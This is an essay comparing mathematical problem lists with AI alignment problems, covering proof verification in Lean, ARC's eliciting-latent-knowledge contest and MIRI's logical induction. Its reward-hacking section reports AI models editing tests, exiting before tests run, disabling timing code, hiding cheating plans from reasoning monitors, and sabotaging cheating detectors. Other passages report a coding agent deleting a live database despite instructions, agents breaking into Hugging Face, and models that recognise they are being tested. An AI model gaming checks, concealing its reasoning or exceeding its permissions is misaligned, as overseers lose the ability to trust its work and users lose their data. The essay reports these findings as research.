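In November 2025 the mathematician Boris Alexeev gave problem 124 to Aristotle, an AI system from the company Harmonic, and it produced a proof in Lean within hours. In Lean Zulip's *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (2025), a discussion among Lean users, Bloom confirmed that the proof was correct and that Erdős had asked this question, but said it was the easier of two versions. The harder version came from a 1996 paper by Erdős and three co-authors, and Erdős posed the easier one alone in two obscure collections in 1997.

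Bloom wondered whether Erdős had miswritten the problem in 1997, but called this pure speculation and noted some evidence against it. The 1996 paper does not mention the easy argument, so its authors may have overlooked it. Terence Tao, who works on Erdős problems, was more definite. Mindplex's *Harmonic's AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* quotes him as saying that Erdős had "omitted a key hypothesis". DeepMind's Lean version also contained an unintended extra assumption, but Aristotle's proof did not use it.

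Mathematicians often respond to a case like this by changing the wording. In the same discussion, Joseph Myers described problems that are much easier as literally stated than as intended. Someone can reword such a problem to exclude the easy argument while keeping the idea. ARC did the same with its early versions of the no-coincidence conjecture. Mathematicians are willing to reword a problem that people have hardly studied, though they would not do this to a famous conjecture.

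DeepMind freezes some sets of problems so that researchers can compare AI systems fairly over time, but this also preserves errors in the statements. An audit of one frozen set of 100 statements found at least 14 that did not match their sources. Four of these were impossible to prove as written, and three were weaker than the original claim. The maintainers put corrections only into the next version.

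Freezing a problem statement does, however, prevent people from adjusting the question to suit an answer. When someone announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, an old question about polynomial maps, a formal proof could confirm it against a statement that contributors had written beforehand.

Even when a problem has an official, carefully written statement, a solution can leave part of the question unanswered. The Clay Institute's problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can be solved by proving any one of four alternatives. In 2026 OpenAI announced a proof of two of them, in which a smooth flow breaks down while an outside force acts on the fluid. This does not settle whether a flow can break down without an outside force.

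### Four of the 2016 problems, ten years later

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (Amodei et al., 2016) listed five problems, worded more loosely than most problems on mathematical lists. Researchers have since made some of them more precise. Meanwhile, AI companies moved from game-playing agents to language models that write software and use computers.

The side effects problem lacked a definition of "change", and Alexander Turner and colleagues offered one in 2020. Their agent is penalized whenever it becomes better or worse able to pursue a set of other goals than if it had done nothing. An agent that breaks a vase can no longer pursue any goal that involves an intact vase, so it is penalized even if nobody specified that vases matter. The method worked in small test worlds, even when the other goals were chosen at random.

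Users now worry about a different kind of accident. In July 2025, a coding agent from Replit deleted a customer's live database after he had told it not to change anything. The robot in the 2016 example broke a vase because nobody had told it to be careful, but this agent had an explicit instruction. Replit responded by separating test databases from live ones, which protects a customer's data without defining what counts as a change.

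Safe exploration also gained a formal version. In 2019 Alex Ray, Joshua Achiam and Dario Amodei proposed that researchers treat it as a problem with two quantities:

maximise expected reward, subject to expected cost ≤ d

Here the cost measures harm and d is a limit the designer chooses. This makes methods easy to compare if someone can say in advance what counts as harm and how much is acceptable. With language-model agents, developers have tended to rely on a sandbox, a closed-off computer system where the agent can make mistakes safely. They then need to know whether the agent can get out, a different question that belongs largely to computer security.

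"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) listed distributional shift as one problem, but it later split into two. In the 2016 version, a speech recogniser was supposed to become less confident when given an unfamiliar accent. Later, an agent trained to collect a coin in a video game went to the wrong place when the coin was moved, but it still avoided obstacles skilfully and did not seem confused. A detector that looks for confusion could easily miss this failure, so researchers gave it its own name, goal misgeneralisation.

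More recently, models have become able to tell testing from real use. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues gave language models transcripts from tests and from ordinary use, and found that the best models could distinguish them much better than chance, though not as well as people. A recogniser trained on clear speech had no comparable ability to detect a test and act differently because of it.

Scalable oversight kept its name, but the problem changed from supervisors lacking time to supervisors being unable to judge the work. A perfect solution to the 2016 pole-balancing experiment would still need someone to reward some of the attempts correctly.

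### Reward hacking from 2016 to 2026

Reward hacking has kept its meaning better than the other problems, which makes it easier to see what else has changed.

In December 2016, Jack Clark and Dario Amodei of OpenAI described an agent that played a boat-racing game called CoastRunners. A human player would assume the aim was to finish the race, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing, and circled there indefinitely. Its boat caught fire, hit other boats and never finished, but on average it scored about 20% more than human players. The game's designers had written the scoring rule, and anyone who watched the boat could see the rule's flaw.

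Nobody can write a scoring rule like that for a good summary or a helpful answer, so researchers began to learn the reward from people. In 2017, Christiano, then at OpenAI, and colleagues published a method in which people compare pairs of short clips or answers, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict which one they prefer. The agent then trains to get high scores from the reward model.

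This removed the need for a hand-written rule but allowed the agent to exploit the judge. In one experiment, a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object learned instead to place itself between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to grasp it. The researchers added thick white lines to the scene to help people judge depth, which solved the problem for that task.

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured a similar effect in language models in 2022. People's judgments are expensive, so they used a large reward model in place of people and trained smaller reward models to imitate it. They then had a language model write n answers to each question and chose the one that a small reward model liked best. As n grew, the small model's score kept rising, but at some point the large model's score began to fall. They found that this formula fitted the gain in the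 large model's score:

gain = d(α − βd)

The quantity d measures how far selection has moved the answers from what the language model would normally write, and α and β are constants that depend on the reward model. The gain from selection is largest at d = α/(2β) and falls to zero at d = α/β. Beyond that point, the chosen answers are worse than unselected ones. With larger reward models, more selection was possible before the score fell.

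In the same year, Joar Skalse and colleagues formally defined reward hacking. They called a proxy "unhackable" if an agent that improves its expected score on the proxy can never do worse on the true reward. They proved that, when an agent may choose among all possible policies, including random ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does or is constant, and therefore useless. Leaving out a few seemingly unimportant details is therefore enough to make a proxy hackable in principle, although a particular agent may never find the hack.

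Coding agents are again scored by something like the rules of a game, because a program either passes its tests or fails them. Unlike the boat, a coding agent can often read and edit the scoring code. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI reported in 2025 that a model in training had learned to make programs exit before the tests ran. They penalised the model whenever it wrote a plan to cheat in its reasoning. With enough of this training, the model often kept cheating but stopped writing the plan down.

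METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, found similar behaviour in OpenAI's o3 that year. When asked to make a program faster, o3 searched the running test for the answer the grader had already computed, returned it, and disabled the timing code. It cheated in about 30% of attempts on a set of research tasks where it could see the scoring code, but in fewer than 1% on a broader set of tasks. METR asked o3 ten times whether behaviour like this followed the user's intentions, and it answered no each time.

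The agent in the boat race in 2016 had no concept of a race, and a designer could reasonably hope to fix its behaviour by giving it better information about the aim. By contrast, o3 cheated even though it could state the aim correctly when asked, at least in this experiment.

Researchers changed their experiments as the problem statement changed. For ImpossibleBench, published in 2025, Ziqian Zhong and colleagues altered the tests in programming tasks to contradict the written instructions. An agent that follows the instructions must fail, so any pass is a sign of cheating. On one version, OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76% of the time. Researchers could not have used this method on CoastRunners, where the agent had no instructions to disobey.

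The possible consequences have grown too. In November 2025, researchers at Anthropic reported that a model that had learned to cheat on coding tests also began to misbehave in other ways, such as sabotaging code meant to detect cheating. The misbehavior spread much less when they told the model during training that cheating on the tests was acceptable, presumably because it no longer learned to associate cheating with being a bad actor. In July 2026, OpenAI agents went beyond their test and broke into Hugging Face.

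The 2016 description still covers the boat, the robot hand and the coding agents, but the systems, proxies, experiments and remedies have all changed. For example, adding white lines to the camera image, a remedy used for the robot hand, does not stop a coding agent from editing its tests.

### Clarifying, replacing, and studying something new

People who say that alignment problems keep changing may have quite different things in mind, and not all of them distinguish alignment from mathematics.

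Clarifying a question means stating more exactly what its author meant. The extra conditions in Erdős problem 978 do this, and so does Skalse and colleagues' definition of an unhackable proxy. Most earlier work still applies after a clarification, because people who understood the problem were already working on the intended version. People are probably not using a list if they never clarify its problems.

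Replacing a question is riskier, especially when the new question keeps the old name. Someone who hears that an AI system has solved problem 124 may think the 1996 conjecture is settled. A company could report progress on scalable oversight after helping only busy supervisors, not those who cannot judge the work. A replacement may well be the better question, as the harder version of problem 124 is, but answering one does not necessarily answer the other. Mathematicians and alignment researchers both need to say which version they have solved.

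The thing being studied changes much more often in alignment than in mathematics. Prime numbers are the same as they were when Riemann posed his hypothesis in 1859. Hilbert's sixth problem, which asks for axioms for physics, comes closest to an exception, but only physicists' theories of matter changed after 1900, not matter itself. AI systems do change, partly because companies train new ones in response to the failures that researchers find in old ones.

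Not every alignment result is temporary. Skalse and colleagues' theorem refers only to rewards and policies, so it applies to both a boat and a coding agent, as long as the task fits its mathematical model. Gao, Schulman and Hilton's formula is less certain to last because they fitted it to particular language models. Anyone using it on a new model would have to measure α and β again and check that the curve still has the same shape.

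## Whether a solution can be recognised

Once a problem's wording is settled, someone has to decide whether a proposed solution solves it. Mathematicians usually leave this to a few experts who read the proof closely, and then to everyone who later tries to use the result. This process is slower and more social than Hilbert's description of a proof suggests.

The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2022) sets out one procedure for recognising a solution. Nobody can submit a solution to the institute directly. It must appear in a refereed publication of worldwide repute, at least two years must pass, and mathematicians around the world must generally accept it. The institute may judge acceptance by the articles, conferences and awards related to the solution. Once these conditions are met, the institute considers appointing a committee of at least three people,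 including two experts, to examine the proof. It does not have to explain its decision and can keep its deliberations secret for fifty years.

The institute can relax its publication requirements if experts advise that a solution is probably correct. The only Millennium Prize it has awarded was for a proof that never appeared in a journal. Grigori Perelman posted his proof of the Poincaré conjecture online in 2002 and 2003, and other mathematicians spent several years working out the details. The institute offered him the prize in 2010, and he turned it down.

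Experts can also fail to decide whether a proof is correct. In 1998 Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which says that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than the way greengrocers stack oranges. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es* recounts that twelve referees spent four years on the proof and would only say they were "99% certain". Hales then had a computer check every step, which took from 2003 to 2014.

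### The solution that stood for 81 years

Hilbert's twenty-first problem shows that experts can also accept a wrong proof. It concerns systems of differential equations in a complex variable x whose coefficients become infinite at certain points. If you follow a solution along a loop around one of those points, it may come back as a different solution, just as √x becomes −√x after one loop around zero. The record of these changes for all loops is called the system's monodromy.

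Hilbert asked whether every possible monodromy, with any choice of points, belongs to some Fuchsian system. That is a system of the form

dy/dx = (A₁/(x − a₁) + … + Aₙ/(x − aₙ)) y

where y is a list of unknown functions, a₁ to aₙ are the chosen points, and each A is a matrix of constants. Near a point a, the coefficients can grow no faster than 1/(x − a).

The Slovenian mathematician Josip Plemelj published a positive answer in 1908. He could find a system with the right monodromy that was Fuchsian at every point except perhaps one, and he thought he could always make it Fuchsian there too. This last step works if at least one of the monodromy matrices can be diagonalised. He had not assumed this, and mathematicians noticed the gap only in the early 1980s.

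In 1989 Andrei Bolibrukh showed that nobody could fill it. His counterexample has three unknown functions and four special points: 0, −1, 1 and ½. One of its equations is

dy₁/dx = (1/x² + 1/(x + 1) − 1/(x − ½)) y₂ + (1/(x − 1) − 1/(x − ½)) y₃

The term 1/x² grows too fast for a Fuchsian system. Bolibrukh had to prove that no other system with the same monodromy avoids this problem. Near a special point, each solution behaves roughly like some power of the distance to the point, and that power is called an exponent. The proof then runs as follows:

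1. Suppose some Fuchsian system has this monodromy. It has three exponents at each of the four points, and in any Fuchsian system all the exponents add up to zero.
2. In Bolibrukh's example, one solution comes back unchanged from every loop. The monodromy forces this solution to have the largest of the three exponents at every point.
3. The components of this solution are ratios of polynomials, so it cannot vanish more than it becomes infinite. Its four exponents therefore add up to zero or less.
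4. But the largest exponents must add up to at least the average, which is zero. This is possible only if the three exponents at each point are equal.
5. Removing this solution leaves a Fuchsian system of two equations, also with equal exponents at each point. Bolibrukh chose his coefficients so that no such system has the required monodromy.

Experts had believed a false theorem for 81 years, even though the problem was precise and anyone could read Plemelj's argument. The counterexample caused no long dispute because any specialist could work through it. Bolibrukh and Vladimir Kostov later proved that the answer is yes for a large class of cases, those with no smaller family of solutions that every loop carries into itself.

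### What a proof assistant checks

A proof assistant such as Lean would have rejected Plemelj's repair, because it accepts a step only if the step follows from what came before. An author writes the statement and the proof in Lean's language. A large program fills in the details the author left out, and a much smaller one, the kernel, checks each elementary step. Only the kernel has to be correct, because it rejects any invalid step the larger program produces.

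People still have to check whether the formal statement is the intended one, whether the code compiles, whether it proves exactly that statement, and whether it exploits a flaw in Lean. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London set out these four tests in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on his Xena blog. He considers them essential when an AI system wrote the code, since the system may have been rewarded for anything that Lean accepts.

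The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge developed with Claude passed all four checks within a day, according to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Number theorists had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Lean's library, and dozens of people compiled the 17 million lines of code. Several kernels, written in different programming languages, then checked an exported copy that could not run any malicious code hidden in the original, and one finished in 28 minutes.

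A kernel can have errors too. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that AI agents are very effective at finding them, and Lean's developers had to publish two reports on kernel bugs in August 2026. Lean now comes with four additional kernels, because two independently written programs are unlikely to share a mistake. Under close human supervision, Claude wrote one of these kernels and the proof that it is consistent. It is a little uncomfortable to have Claude's kernel check Claude's own proof, but the Riemann proof also passed kernels from other developers.

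Other flaws lie outside the kernel. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (September 2026) describes a bogus proof, a few lines long, that Lean marked as correct. The proof used a function that extracts part of a text. Given a request for one character at an extremely distant position, the function's logical definition returned an empty text, but its compiled version returned the whole text. Together, these results can be used to prove that an empty text equals a non-empty one. Any statement follows from that contradiction, including Fermat's Last Theorem.

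Anyone who had Lean list the axioms used in the proof would have caught the trick, because the list included an extra one about trusting the compiler. In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Sutherland (2026) ran this check on Alpöge's code and found only Lean's three standard axioms.

### When the code and the paper differ

A valid Lean proof may also tell readers nothing about the written proof that comes with it. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, demonstrate this with a simple claim:

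x³ − x² − x + 1 ≥ 0 whenever x ≥ −1

GPT-6 Astra was given a wrong proof that relied on factorising an expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² and on the claim that neither factor is ever negative. The factorisation is wrong because at x = 0 the product is −1, while the original expression is 1. When asked to turn this proof into Lean code, the model returned a valid proof that used the right factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Lean correctly accepted the code, but the original argument was still wrong.

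Bastounis and his co-authors found the same kind of mismatch in OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, published on 8 September 2026 with both a written proof and a Lean version. One estimate in the paper bounds a function's derivatives using four further derivatives of another function, but the corresponding Lean theorem needs five. Another bound differs in both its form and its proof. They argue that the Lean code does not show the paper to be correct, but they do not claim that the paper is wrong.

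Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the code contains a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem as OpenAI stated it. OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. In early November mathematicians were still trying to follow the written one, and the result was far from meeting Clay's conditions for the prize, which OpenAI has said it will not claim.

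Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University later announced a stronger result, in which the flow breaks down without any outside force. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* reported that nobody outside their team had checked it by 22 November. They had also not yet released a numerical certificate that their proof depends on.

### Checking hundreds of results

In February 2026, eleven mathematicians posted ten questions from their own unpublished research to test AI systems on problems whose answers the systems could not have seen (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, *First Proof*, 2026). The mathematicians had already proved the answers, which they kept encrypted for a week while people and AI companies worked on the questions.

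They did not grade the results, so the companies had to find their own judges. OpenAI at first thought that six of its model's ten attempts were probably correct, then decided that one of the six was wrong. Google DeepMind asked experts to assess its system Aletheia. A majority accepted its solutions to six problems, but the experts disagreed about one of these. Even with the authors' own proof for comparison, a different proof of the same statement was not always quick to assess.

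*First Proof Second Batch* (2026) calls the February round an informal experiment. For the second round, which ran from March to June, the organisers designed the problems as a formal benchmark and graded the answers themselves.

OpenAI's release of 6 October was too large for this kind of care. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* reports that the company gave the model about 4,000 problems and published 722 manuscripts. Around 45% of them came with some Lean code. By mid-November OpenAI had retracted three of the manuscripts without code because of a sign error, and Buzzard wrote that nobody had yet systematically applied his tests to those with code. The three retractions are weak evidence of how many errors remain, since it isn't clear how many of the manuscripts experts have read.

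A correct proof does not show how the system found it. Andrew Sutherland, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology mathematician who checked the Riemann proof, said people should treat claims that a single agent solved a problem from one prompt as "unverified" until others can repeat them (Engadget, *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*). OpenAI had not released the model or its prompts.

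On 26 October OpenAI announced that a model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, a part of particle physics, exists as a rigorous mathematical object. The claim is related to another of Clay's problems. OpenAI kept the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists decided whether they were convinced, so nobody else outside the company could check it.

Mathematicians also want to know why a theorem is true, which they can't learn from a machine check. Alpöge warned that his summary of some steps in the Riemann proof "might make zero sense", according to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster*. Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) offers a 265-page draft in ordinary mathematical language, but the draft still rests on thirteen unproved hypotheses. The answer is hardly in doubt, but much of the work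 remains for anyone who values a problem for its methods, as Hilbert did.

Clay has not decided whether the Riemann proof can win the prize. Its president, Martin Bridson, told the BBC that the rules came from "a pre-AI era", as IBTimes Australia reports.

### A contest judged by counterexample

Most alignment problems have nothing like a proof assistant's kernel to check solutions, but researchers have tried to judge them strictly. In December 2021 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) published a problem it called eliciting latent knowledge, and in early 2022 it offered prizes of $5,000 to $50,000 for ideas.

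ARC imagined an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. The system includes a network, the predictor, that predicts what the security cameras will show after any sequence of actions. A thief might take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the cameras. The predicted video could then look normal even though the predictor's internal state contains the information that the diamond is gone. The task is to train a second network, the reporter, that reads this internal state and truthfully answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?"

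The obvious method is to train the reporter on cases where people know the answer, but two different reporters would do equally well on those cases. One truthfully reports what the predictor has worked out, while the other reports what a person watching the video would believe. Their answers differ only when the video would fool a person, and the training data cannot include correct answers for such cases if nobody can recognise them.

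ARC judged proposals through a game between a builder and a breaker. The builder describes a training method, and the breaker describes a plausible world in which that method produces the wrong reporter. For example, the builder might penalise complicated reporters in the hope that honest translation is simpler than modelling a human observer. The breaker could reply that the predictor's concepts might be so unlike human ones that translation is the more complicated of the two. The method then fails in that world, and the builder has to change it.

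ARC received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of between $5,000 and $20,000, plus 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. No entry solved the problem, and nobody won $50,000. ARC was paying for ideas that got past the counterexamples it already had, or that seemed promising in some other way.

Several winners proposed training the reporter to give answers that help another AI system. A reporter that only imitates a human observer would seem to help little, since the other system could do the same imitation. ARC's counterexample was a reporter that gives the human observer's answers but hides useful information in their wording, so it helps the other system while still misleading people.

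This is a demanding test, and it let ARC reject many ideas without running an experiment. But it is weaker than Bolibrukh's counterexample in two ways. First, ARC had to judge whether an imagined world was realistic enough to count. Bolibrukh gave explicit equations, so nobody had to decide whether they were plausible. Second, when ARC could not break a proposal, it might just not have thought of the right world yet. ARC's later work on explanations for neural networks, including the no-coincidence conjecture, is partly an attempt to replace this kind of judgment with mathematics.

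### What reviewers said about MIRI's theorems

Some alignment papers contain theorems, including papers from MIRI's agent foundations agenda. In 2016 the grant-maker Open Philanthropy was considering whether to fund MIRI, so it asked its technical advisers and a group of outside academics to review recent papers from that agenda.

Open Philanthropy reported strong reservations based on the reviews. Its advisers broadly thought MIRI had made limited progress on its agenda, and that the agenda had limited potential to reduce the risks of advanced AI compared with other research. Open Philanthropy still gave MIRI $500,000, partly because it wanted to support a range of approaches and was unsure of its own judgment.

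Most of these objections were about the importance of MIRI's results, so a correct proof could not answer them. Mathematicians argue about importance too, but they don't need to agree on it to say that somebody has solved a problem on Hilbert's list. MIRI's theorems were meant to be steps towards safe AI, so a reviewer had to judge how much progress each one made, and there was no accepted way to do that.

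The verdict also depended on the reviewer and the paper. In 2017 Open Philanthropy received a very positive review from a machine learning researcher it regarded as outstanding. The review was of logical induction, MIRI's method for assigning probabilities to unproved mathematical statements. Partly because of this review, Open Philanthropy then gave MIRI a much larger grant of $3.75 million over three years, but it did not say that its advisers now agreed about the agenda.

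### Whether checking is easier than solving

How much this matters depends partly on who will do the research. If AI systems do most of it, people may only need to recognise good work. Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, made this case in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), arguing that evaluating something is usually easier than producing it.

Leike gave examples from many areas in which evaluating something is easier than producing it. Most computer scientists believe that some problems are hard to solve even though a computer can check their solutions quickly. A spectator can see who won a match without being able to play well. People can compare phones they could not build, and a reviewer can assess a paper in far less time than it took to write. He thought the same would hold for alignment research, so people could delegate much of it to AI systems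 and evaluate the results themselves.

John Wentworth replied the same month in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*. The computer scientists' example covers only problems defined as having solutions that are easy to check, so it cannot show that solutions to other problems are easy to check. He pointed out that a computer program can be harder to check than to write. Anyone can write a program they know will eventually stop, by keeping it simple enough to understand. But Alan Turing proved that no general method can tell whether an arbitrary program will stop, so you may have no way to tell whether a stranger's program will.

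Wentworth has also used a more ordinary example, the single-hose portable air conditioner. It blows hot air out of the window, which draws warm air into the house through gaps elsewhere. Buyers tend to give these machines good reviews because they feel the cold air in front of them and may not think to measure the temperature in the rest of the house.

The Riemann proof is strong evidence for Leike's side within mathematics. A kernel took half an hour to check an argument that mathematicians had failed to find in 167 years. But checking 17 million lines would have been hopeless without a formal language, an agreed statement and years of work on the library behind them.

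Leike expected people to have help when evaluating alignment research. William Saunders and colleagues, including Leike, had shown in 2022 that people found about 50% more flaws in summaries when they were given critiques written by an AI system. This supports using AI to help with checking, though the experiment could not measure how many flaws both the people and the system missed. Alignment research is hardest to evaluate when a mistake produces no visible failure until later, or when the author might want to hide it. Wentworth's examples are most persuasive for those cases, and Leike's for work that someone can test.

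### Models that notice the test

Unlike a proof, which stays the same when a referee checks it, an AI model may behave differently if it detects that it is being tested. This is a problem for any success criterion based on behaviour.

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for deception, reported an attempt to train models not to act covertly, such as by secretly breaking a rule or withholding information the user needs. They gave the models written principles against this and trained them to reason about those principles before acting. They then measured how often the models still acted covertly in more than 180 test environments, many of them unlike those used in training.

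| Model | Covert actions before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 13% | 0.4% |
| OpenAI o4-mini | 8.7% | 0.3% |

The figures show about a thirtyfold improvement, but the trained models also wrote more often in their reasoning that they were probably being tested. To check whether this affected the result, the researchers altered the written reasoning. Making the models more likely to think they were in a test reduced covert actions, and removing such thoughts increased them. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from models that had learned to recognise an evaluation, though the researchers could not say exactly how much.

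Anthropic found something similar in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that autumn. In about 13% of conversations with an automated auditor, the model's output included statements that it might be in a test. When researchers suppressed internal patterns associated with suspicion of being tested, some kinds of misbehaviour increased. This check is useful because it does not require a more convincing test, but it is limited by how well researchers can identify the right patterns.

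By February 2026 the problem had become serious enough to stop an evaluation. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the report published with the model, describes Apollo Research's preliminary tests of early versions. Apollo saw no egregious misalignment but found that the model very often said it was being tested. Apollo concluded that it could learn little about whether the model was aligned without substantial further experiments.

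Code written to exploit a bug in the proof checker Lean fails every time once developers fix the bug. Fixing an alignment test is less conclusive, because evaluators who make the test more realistic don't know whether a model has stopped noticing that it is being tested or has only stopped saying so.

### Whether alignment is mostly solved

Researchers citing these tests have started to disagree about how much of the alignment problem is left. People who say it is mostly solved have no agreed list of the remaining steps, whereas a mathematician who called a theorem mostly proved could name the missing steps, and others could check whether any had been left out.

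In January 2026 Leike, by then at Anthropic, published the essay *Alignment is not solved but it increasingly looks solvable*. He pointed out that recent models had scored better and better on automated audits for misaligned behaviour. In his view, people only need a model that is about as good at alignment research as they are and trustworthy enough to do it, so they do not have to align a superintelligence directly.

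His colleague Evan Hubinger had argued in November 2025 that alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem. Hubinger agreed that current models were fairly well aligned, but thought the difficult parts had not yet come up, such as supervising systems more capable than their supervisors, or training on long tasks that reward a model for gaining power. So the two largely accept the same evidence about today's models but disagree about how much it reveals about later ones.

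David Dalrymple's change of mind is the most striking, because he helped develop Guaranteed Safe AI, the proposal to verify AI systems against mathematical specifications. In 2024 he thought powerful AI systems might all be misaligned, and wanted people to coordinate on formal verification and strict confinement. By early 2026 he had considerably lowered his estimate of that danger. He thought some powerful models were aligned, and wanted to help those models cooperate on verification and computer security.

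Dalrymple could be right about those models, but he is judging them by how they behave, without the kind of proof he once wanted. Leike also relies partly on behaviour, as measured by the kind of audits that gave Anthropic too little warning of its cybersecurity incidents.

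## Whether solving the listed problems achieves the goal

Suppose a researcher proves that a certain training method always produces honest models, and every expert accepts the proof. An accepted proof would finish the work on one of Hilbert's problems, but in alignment a lot would still be left to do. Engineers would need a version of the method that works on a large model in a realistic amount of time. The model would also have to stay honest after whatever else its developer does to it, since later training might undo the method's effect. And the developer would have to choose to use the method, even if it made the model slower or less profitable.

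Mathematicians usually value a solved problem as a result in itself, whereas alignment researchers want the solution to help them align AI. They can therefore solve a problem on the list and still be far from that goal, as happened with logical induction, which came out of MIRI's 2014 agenda.

### Logical induction

The twin prime conjecture says that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2. When Yitang Zhang proved that infinitely many pairs differ by less than some fixed bound, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (*Logical Induction*, 2016) were tempted to become more confident in the conjecture, but they had no principled way to decide how much more.

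Ordinary probability theory doesn't help, because it assumes that a reasoner already knows every logical consequence of what they know. Under its rules, if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, then every statement implies that it is, including 1 + 1 = 2. A reasoner who obeys the rule must therefore be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2, even without having calculated it.

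It was also unclear what would count as a solution. Since at least 1950, people had proposed requirements for a good reasoner. For example, if a reasoner gives each of many statements a probability of 30%, about 30% of them should turn out to be true. Garrabrant and colleagues collected these requirements and found a single condition that implies formal versions of ten of them.

They treat the reasoner's beliefs as prices in a market. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 75 cents means a probability of 75%. The prices can change every day, and the rest of the setting is as follows:

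- A deductive process publishes a growing list of theorems, like a community of mathematicians adding checked proofs to a database.
- A trader decides each day what to buy and sell, based on the prices so far. An efficiently computable trader must work out its strategy for day n in a time polynomial in n.
- A trader exploits the market if its possible losses stay below some fixed amount while its possible gains grow without limit. Gains and losses count as possible if the theorems published so far have not ruled them out.

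The prices meet the logical induction criterion if no efficiently computable trader can exploit them.

Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" is stuck at 50 cents, and a trader buys one share every day. If the proof appears on day t, the trader has risked at most t × 50 cents by then. From that day on, every share is worth $1, so after n days the trader is ahead by n × 50 cents. This profit grows without limit, so the prices fail the criterion.

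A trader can even profit from statements that are never proved or disproved. Suppose the axioms prove "A or B" but prove neither A nor B. The trader spends $5 on ten shares of A at 20 cents and ten of B at 30 cents. Once "A or B" is proved, at least one of the two must be true, so the shares are together worth at least $10. Prices that meet the criterion must therefore reflect logical connections between statements as well as proofs of individual statements.

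The main theorem is that, for any deductive process, a computer program can generate prices that meet the criterion. The idea of the proof is this:

1. For any one trader, there are prices at which it does not want to buy or sell anything.
2. Combine the traders into one large trader, including more of them each day.
3. Every day, set the prices so that the large trader does not want to trade. No trader can then make unlimited profits.

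The first step would fail if traders could switch abruptly from buying to selling as the price changed. Consider a statement that says its own price is below 50 cents. At any price below 50 cents the statement is true, so traders would want to buy. At 50 cents or more it is false, so they would want to sell. There would be no price at which they stopped trading. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore allow only strategies that change gradually as prices change. A trader who buys at one price and sells at another must then do neither at some price in between.

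Other good properties follow because a market without them would offer someone an easy profit. If a price kept swinging between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could buy low and sell high forever, so every price must eventually settle. If late digits of π are as hard to predict as they seem, the price of "the nth digit of π is a 7" approaches 10 cents as n grows. If a program can quickly list a series of provable statements, their prices approach $1 as the series goes on, even if the proofs take much longer to find.

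### Why the theorem was not enough

The paper was a success as mathematics. The computer scientist Aaronson, in *Stuff That's Happened*, called it a major paper on a question his blog readers had raised repeatedly. It also won over the machine learning researcher who reviewed it for Open Philanthropy.

But the paper acknowledges that logical inductors are "not intended for practical use" and that their running time is "abysmal". They don't choose actions or decide which questions are worth thinking about. The criterion also constrains prices only in the long run. Changing the prices on any finite number of days would not violate it, so it doesn't determine how confident a mathematician should be in the twin prime conjecture today, which was the question the paper opened with.

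Garrabrant and colleagues hoped logical induction would be useful indirectly. Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction, published in 1964, describes an ideal method that no computer can run, but its basic idea of consulting many experts and rewarding the accurate ones is now common in machine learning. Logical induction might similarly help engineers build systems that reason reliably about computer programs and about themselves. MIRI's *New paper* (2016), which announced the result, gave the example of guessing whether a program has a bug before anyone has proved it. Today's language models make guesses of this kind, but they learned to do this from text and rewards, without a logical inductor.

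At the end of 2020, MIRI's leaders said that a research programme begun in 2017, separate from the work on the theorem, had largely failed, meaning they no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main effort. In January 2024, MIRI announced that it would put policy and communications ahead of research. It had become more doubtful that technical alignment work would succeed in time unless policy gave researchers longer.

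People outside MIRI's leadership give other reasons too. In *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom*, a 2026 LessWrong discussion, one commenter recalls MIRI saying around 2012 to 2014 that alignment was more of a mathematics problem than a programming problem. The commenter says MIRI then "mostly gave up" on completing its agenda in time.

Another commenter thinks that many of the problems were too hard or too vague. Agent foundations had relied from the beginning on proofs about programs in general, which are difficult because programs are so varied. Some of its problems also required reasoning about what would follow if a false mathematical statement were true. Formalising such reasoning would first require some philosophy to decide what it should look like.

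One of the most pessimistic comments appears to come from Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who co-wrote the logical induction paper. He wrote that three times as much alignment research as he knows of from the past two decades would not come close to solving alignment.

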